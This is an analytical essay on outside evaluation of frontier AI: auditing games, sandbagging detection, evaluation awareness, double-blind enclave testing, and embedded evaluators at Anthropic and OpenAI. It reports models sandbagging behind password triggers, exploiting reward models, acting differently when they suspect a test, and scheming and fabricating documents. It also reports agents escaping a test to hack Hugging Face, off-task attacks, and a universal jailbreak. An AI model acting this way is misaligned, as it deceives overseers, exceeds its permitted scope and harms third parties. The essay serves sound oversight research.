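An auditing game that Anthropic published in March 2025 tested whether access makes a difference. Its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective to get high scores from the automatic scoring models that developers use in training, including by exploiting those models' errors. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it. All three teams with the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

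This is suggestive, but only four teams took part, and the fourth lacked both the weights and the data, so it is unclear which mattered more. The researchers also planted the objective themselves, and one that arose by accident might leave fewer traces in the training data.

Britain's AI Security Institute later ran its own game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A red team trained five models. Some underperformed on evaluations unless they received a kind of password, and others were decoys. The red team also added distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbaggers, and the researchers studied ten detection methods.

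*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that training reliably brought out the models' hidden abilities, but prompting did not. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance, a method that requires fine-tuning access. However, training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This matters little for measuring capability, but it's a serious problem for showing that a model was deceptive.

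### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use. Evaluators can look for such suspicions in the model's chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with AVERI, argues that evaluation awareness makes access to a model's internals necessary.

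The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3. They edited the model's reasoning and counted how often it took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because they changed the reasoning directly, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be. However, the experiment covered only one model, and it required only the ability to edit the chain of thought, not access to activations.

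Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's work on unspoken awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic analysed activations in Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model expressed its awareness in words in 0.8%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Outside evaluators without the same tools could not repeat or check these experiments.

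Apollo wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. On the scale above, this is AL2 plus part of AL3. If a developer uses internal methods to make a model less aware of being tested, it should give external evaluators an equivalent. More generally, Apollo asks developers to give external evaluators the same access as internal ones unless they can show that the external evaluators don't need it.

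Parity seems the strongest of these demands. If a developer needed activations to reach its own conclusion, it can hardly claim that an outsider could confirm that conclusion without them. But Apollo overstates its case when it tells evaluators to assume that a model's awareness of being tested materially affects every black-box result. This awareness mainly undermines reassuring results, since a model that lies in a test despite having every reason to behave has still lied. Suppressing an internal pattern may also change more than the model's belief that it is being tested, so its resulting behaviour may not match what it would do in deployment.

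It is uncertain how much models' awareness of being evaluated distorts current results. thezvi reported that this awareness was much higher in Gemini 4 Argon than in earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence on whether it mattered was mixed.

Apollo has since asked for access to the training process too, according to the newsletter MINT Research. It argues that scheming might appear partway through training and later training might hide it, so a test of the finished model would miss it. Evaluators would examine checkpoints, then training data, and finally how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo tested checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. In one scenario, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier checkpoint. This shows that a model's tendencies can change a great deal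 during training, but not that they disappear before training ends, as they would have to for tests of the finished model to be misleading.

### Why each side keeps secrets

Developers have good reasons not to give evaluators full access. In the Google-supported paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists. They worry that someone could turn the model into a weapon as a result.

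Even an honest evaluator can leak sensitive information. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture to anyone who analyses enough of them. A list of successful attacks on a classifier would be valuable to a criminal who broke into the evaluator's computers. And an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. An API can offer some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and accounts can expire on a set date. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on the developer's premises, as embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now do. These measures take up the time of the developer's staff, who may be busy with a release. Still, trade secrets are a better reason to set conditions on access than to refuse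 it, since companies already let financial auditors and security testers see comparable secrets.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If the questions get into training data, even without any cheating, a later model may do well because it has seen them before. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator that tests through an ordinary API sends its questions to the developer in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily check.

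An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run the test in private. To keep the test private with a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark. Until recently, either the developer had to risk exposing its weights or the evaluator had to risk exposing its test.

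### Testing Gemini without seeing it

In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a way meant to keep both secrets. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

Both tests used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip and vouches for a matching public key, so outsiders can recognise messages from a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and uses it to scramble everything in the enclave's memory, so anyone inspecting the memory from outside would see only the scrambled version.

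The parties also need to know what the enclave will do with their data. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the set of fingerprints, a process called attestation. A party can build the same software from public source code and compare fingerprints before it sends any data.

But attestation only helps if both sides can read the software, and here both had code they wanted to hide. Google's code for running the model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator's code may reveal how it scores answers. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side approve code that the other has partly blacked out. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only approved operations, such as adding or multiplying numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

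The procedure, which runs on software called PySyft from the nonprofit OpenMined, goes roughly like this:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One party starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model or the benchmark to build against.
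5. Each party uploads its real material through an encrypted channel and reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the prompts through the model and releases the results to whichever party the two sides agreed on beforehand.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google did not see the prompts or the model's responses, and that neither evaluator saw the weights. Only AVERI could decrypt the results of its test, and it then graded them.

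Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues had already built a prototype for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other, described in *Attestable Audits*. In 2024 Anthropic and the British institute had tried PySyft with GPT-2, an old public model, and a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. According to its organisers, the Gemini test was the first in which both sides had something valuable to protect.

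The guarantee was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Google found it too much work to rebuild the model's code entirely from open-source parts, so the parties could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce Google's builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. That is probably true of this test, but AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, and Google was both the developer being tested and the owner of the cloud.

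The model was also small and cheap, and it had been on the market for about a year. It fitted on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters as the next step. They put the computing overhead below 5%, based on earlier measurements of the chip. Legal agreements and code review took far more effort. Keeping prompts secret also doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can recognise a question as a test without having seen it before.

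The partners published the method but no safety score for Gemini. The public therefore doesn't know how well Gemini answered the questions, though it has good evidence that Google didn't see them in advance. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, as MINT Research noted. Keeping the results confidential is defensible for a first trial of the technology, and AVERI and Google disclosed the trial's technical weaknesses in some detail.

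## Evaluators working inside developers and their right to publish

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to bring outside evaluators into the companies, according to the French technology site Clubic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the same day that his company would follow. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, on very different terms.

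### Why evaluators moved inside

A short test before release misses the months in which a developer's staff may already be using a model, often as an agent with access to the company's code. Such a test also can't show whether models are learning to evade the company's monitors, as METR said of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That was far too little time to read all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that these agents'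 output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. With a longer stay, people could have checked more of it.

An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes. After an incident, METR would want to read the transcripts, interview employees and study whether the training conditions had encouraged the behaviour. An evaluator with only API access might reproduce the behaviour but couldn't tell whether the training had rewarded it, or whether staff had already noticed it and done nothing.

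Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a further reason. The company wants to account publicly for its decisions but considers some of the evidence too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Instead, evaluators see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. This arrangement is useful to the public only if the evaluators are free to report bad news, so most of the argument since September has been about publication.

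Evaluators moved inside developers gradually. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risks, Anthropic gave it unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. Each of these was a single task with an agreed end. Embedding is supposed to be more continuous, though OpenAI's first agreements are also for limited periods.

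### The Frontier Risk Report as an earlier model

METR tried another arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, the four developers gave it access to internal models and to non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast each company was progressing. METR was assessing the companies, so it didn't tie the exercise to any model release.

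METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down.

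The companies therefore controlled much of the evidence but not the conclusions. This was a real improvement on earlier agreements, but the companies could still affect the result, as METR openly acknowledged. Any company could have silently withdrawn for any reason before approving its information. Those with alarming information to hide would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, so such a report may make the industry look safer than it is. METR allowed this partly because its work depends on good relations with developers.

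Those relations also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It published a general statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. This statement is useful, but METR itself had to judge what was important, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without mention.

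METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing suggests that it hid a major danger. But its candour shows that a right to publish is less useful if the evaluator hesitates to use it. The new terms also did not become the norm immediately, since OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's post on Sol a month later.

### The bargaining in October

Before Anthropic or OpenAI announced its terms for embedding evaluators, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

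The companies' fear is reasonable, because the training details an evaluator may need to explain a risk can also be valuable to a competitor. Suppose an evaluator found that a new training method made a model much better at hiding its intentions. Describing the method would reveal the company's secret, but saying only that "training creates a risk" would give readers almost nothing to assess.

Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automated checks on new logins, scans of software, security audits at least once a year, and a rule that alerts unresolved after 12 hours go to someone more senior. But in August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case, though a developer could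 reasonably ask whether a more capable attacker would have.

On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that evaluators disclose redactions and any limits on their access. Reuters reported the proposal the next day, along with Anthropic's terms, which meet much of it.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter as much as the hardware, since newcomers to a large company rarely know which documents to ask for.

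Three kinds of information remain off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic excludes architecture because evaluators may also work with its competitors, though Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, for example, METR would have to rely on that exception to find out why.

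METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, lists customer data, privileged information and architecture among these categories. If that is right, Anthropic's redactions are fairly tightly limited to much the same information as it can withhold.

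METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. If METR wrote that the company had removed a passage and that readers would probably be more worried if they had seen it, the company might prefer to have the passage published. But the threat is credible only if METR is willing to damage its relationship with Anthropic, and in the Frontier Risk Report it was reluctant to press such disputes.

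In return, the METR team accepts binding agreements and keeps its work separate from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see it. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but fewer colleagues at METR can check the team's reasoning before it publishes.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic gives them for the task, and need its approval to publish.
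- The second tier provides more information and the right to publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge in public.
- The third tier, which METR is in, adds near-employee access to similar publication rights.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, is also a newer evaluator with more limited rights. Anthropic has begun talks with Hugging Face.

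Starting new partners in a lower tier makes some sense, because Anthropic needs to find out whether they can keep secrets and do the work. But a first-tier evaluator that hopes for promotion has a reason to write an agreeable first review, and Anthropic decides whether to publish it. A favourable first-tier review therefore deserves less weight than the same conclusion from METR, even on a subject where the first-tier evaluator has more expertise, as may well be the case with biological weapons.

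### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than anyone outside, and the public may suffer if it takes too many. An examiner who is there every day can notice trouble that wouldn't appear in an annual report. The comparison describes the main reason for embedding quite well, though Anthropic admits it is imperfect.

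The comparison with bank examiners fails mainly because METR has less power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can demand documents and order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank doesn't choose the examiner. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. It can criticise what it finds but can't stop a training run, and Anthropic decided in advance which information to withhold. Anthropic could also decline to continue the arrangement, which no large bank can do with its regulator.

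Unlike most bank examiners, METR is free to publish its findings. In the United States, an examiner's findings about a bank are generally confidential, and the regulator acts on them in private. METR has no regulatory powers, so its influence comes almost entirely from publishing. If a developer required the same secrecy, an evaluator without those powers would have very little influence.

The small number of evaluators is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Banks, by comparison, get teams of examiners who rotate and draw on decades of established practice. Krell also expects six newcomers with an employee's access to spend most of their time just keeping up with the volume of documents that employees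 produce. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped that this kind of access would become standard.

Krell is probably right that METR can't examine everything, but it doesn't have to. It can choose the questions that matter most for severe risks and investigate them using the company's records. Its conclusions will be strongest on those questions, and readers shouldn't take its silence on the rest as approval. Rotation is harder to arrange with such a small team, but there is still reason to do it, because people who share an office for a year tend to start seeing things the same way.

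### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR for that investigation.

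In its first statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no further details but said its work required a high degree of trust.

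The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had said wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him attributing his dismissal to his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang thought her former colleagues would conclude that anyone who worked closely with such groups could be dismissed next.

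The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between its researchers and external ones. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to bringing evaluators in.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons for not publishing the details of a personnel case, and a company that can't rely on its staff to follow disclosure rules will probably give evaluators less access. But OpenAI's staff have to decide what they can safely tell an evaluator, and they know only that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR says he lost that job for talking to them, so some will say as little as possible. Clear written rules on what employees may discuss would help both sides.

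### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The programme has common protocols for setting the scope, working on site, resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing, but the work differs a great deal among the four organisations.

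Apollo's agreement is the most developed. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developer. The team will assess four claims, which thezvi quotes in full: that training did not give models an incentive to do so, that strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged, along with researchers who can explain the material.

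Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and it has to say which questions it couldn't assess.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish this information only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it finds no logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, it can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and that this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but gives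 the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the facts that are hardest to document.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, so an employee with a complaint can't raise it in confidence. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

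METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI will let METR sample checkpoints, monitoring data, and records of the model's attempts during training and testing. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but they have not yet settled its scope.

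Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for its review of the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents, in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe enough. OpenAI must approve the staff beforehand and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

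Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to examine. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety work, will receive the full version of the report, and Transluce can take disputes to it. These arrangements provide a useful check inside OpenAI.

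Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI looks more like technical help than an assessment. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools to monitor training runs and find faults. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

| Arrangement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
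| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Near-employee access for six staff; no customer data, privileged information or, as a rule, model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic (first tier) | One chapter of the August risk report | Whatever Anthropic provides for the task | Only with Anthropic's approval |
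| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, over four months | Selected models, data and monitoring records for six staff; approved employees | Two reports; redactions, but not merely for unfavourable findings; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Checkpoints, samples of training and test records, monitoring data from that run | Under OpenAI's common protocols |
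| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests, over six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Editorial control, with redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

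Critics quickly objected that the evaluators did not have employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones criticized OpenAI for having the final say on much of the investigation and for giving each evaluator different terms.

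The three dismissed researchers also see the programme as a retreat, and they argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalled that evaluators were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised far more, and nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said evaluators would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord that developers signed in September. thezvi finds that plausible but points out that Altman's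 earlier pledge went much further.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The lack of a common standard is a weak excuse, since Altman had named a standard himself and Anthropic had come close to it a month before.

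OpenAI's narrower approach has some merit. Brundage and colleagues had complained that developers rarely made claims specific enough for outsiders to confirm, and Apollo now has four such claims, each of which could prove false. A team with a defined question and four months may well answer it better than a team with broad access and no particular plan. But OpenAI helped choose the questions, and as thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. At Anthropic, METR can investigate the company's practices and publish what it finds.

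OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release them.

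## What outside evaluators have found, missed and caused

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have only just started, so nearly all the evidence on how well outside evaluation works comes from shorter engagements with less access. Evaluators in those engagements found faults in developers' arguments and safeguards, but none is publicly known to have stopped a release. In 2026, one evaluator's tests led several developers' models to break into real companies.

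### METR's objection to the February report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model might automate research and development in some field. It argued, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, that the risk of a catastrophe from this was very low.

METR reviewed this part of the report using some non-public material and concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR's broader objection was that the argument overlooked an intermediate danger, that AI could substantially speed up AI research long before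 it could do all of it.

METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

This is a sensible way to judge the risk in May, but part of the reassurance came from Opus 4.6 having been on the market for three months without anything going wrong. If the model had been dangerous, that evidence would have come too late to prevent harm.

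METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report and, in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate. In a similar exchange in March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. The public learned from the reviews of the R&D section that Anthropic's reasoning was weak, and Anthropic agreed to revise some of it. There is no sign that these reviews changed how the company used or sold the model.

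### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

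According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section they reviewed argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from most of what remains. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, and it had Claude review the assessment. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

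METR had learnt more about how well the safeguards work in practice by attacking Anthropic's monitoring in March. METR's *Updates* records that this exercise uncovered several novel vulnerabilities, as did the later one with Redwood Research at OpenAI. In both cases, outsiders found faults that the developer had missed.

METR had eleven weeks to review the section on automated research and much better access, including test scores for unreleased models, data on how Anthropic trained them, and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, whereas Anthropic had said they had not.

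Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that AI crosses the line when it speeds up Anthropic's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its AI development. If METR is right, those protections were due earlier than Anthropic believed.

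METR's accompanying study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows why the access mattered. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. The figures included three internal models more capable than any the public had seen. Without them, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. An evaluator that tested only public models might well have concluded that nothing unusual was happening.

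In informal Slack polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey, and by that standard this estimate deserves little weight.

The study apparently did not surprise Anthropic's leaders much. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The public had much more to learn from the study, but METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing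 what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

That argument is hard to dismiss, since METR's worry is that AI research is accelerating. But readers have to take much of METR's explanation on trust, including its estimate of how much of the speed-up is due to AI. A second evaluator with the same access could check that estimate without revealing anything to competitors.

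McCandlish also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position under its safety policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic had already updated its threshold for automated AI research in the August report. It is unclear whether METR's complaint in May prompted that change, but by November METR was describing the danger it had accused Anthropic of overlooking, a large acceleration well short of full automation.

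### Fixes that outsiders did not check

In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, publicly or inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in its system card for Claude 4. In Apollo's tests the snapshot schemed and deceived at high rates. It fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading programs.

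Few evaluators have given such blunt advice in public, but the advice did not prevent a release that Anthropic would otherwise have made. Anthropic had found the same behaviour in its own tests of the snapshot. It believed the behaviour arose mainly because the model followed harmful system prompts too readily, a problem the company had since largely corrected. It then released a later version without a comparable assessment by Apollo. The correction may well have worked, but the public had only Anthropic's evidence that it did.

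Something similar happened in April 2026, when the British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability and safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. After six hours of work, AISI's experts also found a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across many requests.

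OpenAI said that it fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that AISI was unable to test properly whether the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model to the public anyway. AISI's test was probably very useful, because it found a serious vulnerability before criminals could use it, and OpenAI says it fixed that vulnerability. Still, the public needed to know about the safeguards on the released version, and AISI could not vouch for them.

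In principle, this is easy to fix. A developer could give the evaluator a few days with the final version to repeat the tests that had failed. This would cost much less than a full evaluation, though it might delay a release.

AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra focused more on the model's own conduct than on its safeguards. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, considerably more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. These attacks took place in a simulation, and the tests provide little evidence of what a customer could have got from the released product, but by then other models had already attacked real companies in much the same way.

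### The attack on Hugging Face

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR had concluded in its Frontier Risk Report that developers' internal agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations. The attack was roughly the kind of behaviour METR had been worried about, and the report covered models from February and March, so METR can hardly be blamed for misjudging those of July. But there is no public sign that any outside evaluator warned OpenAI about this test or expected so many agents to work together.

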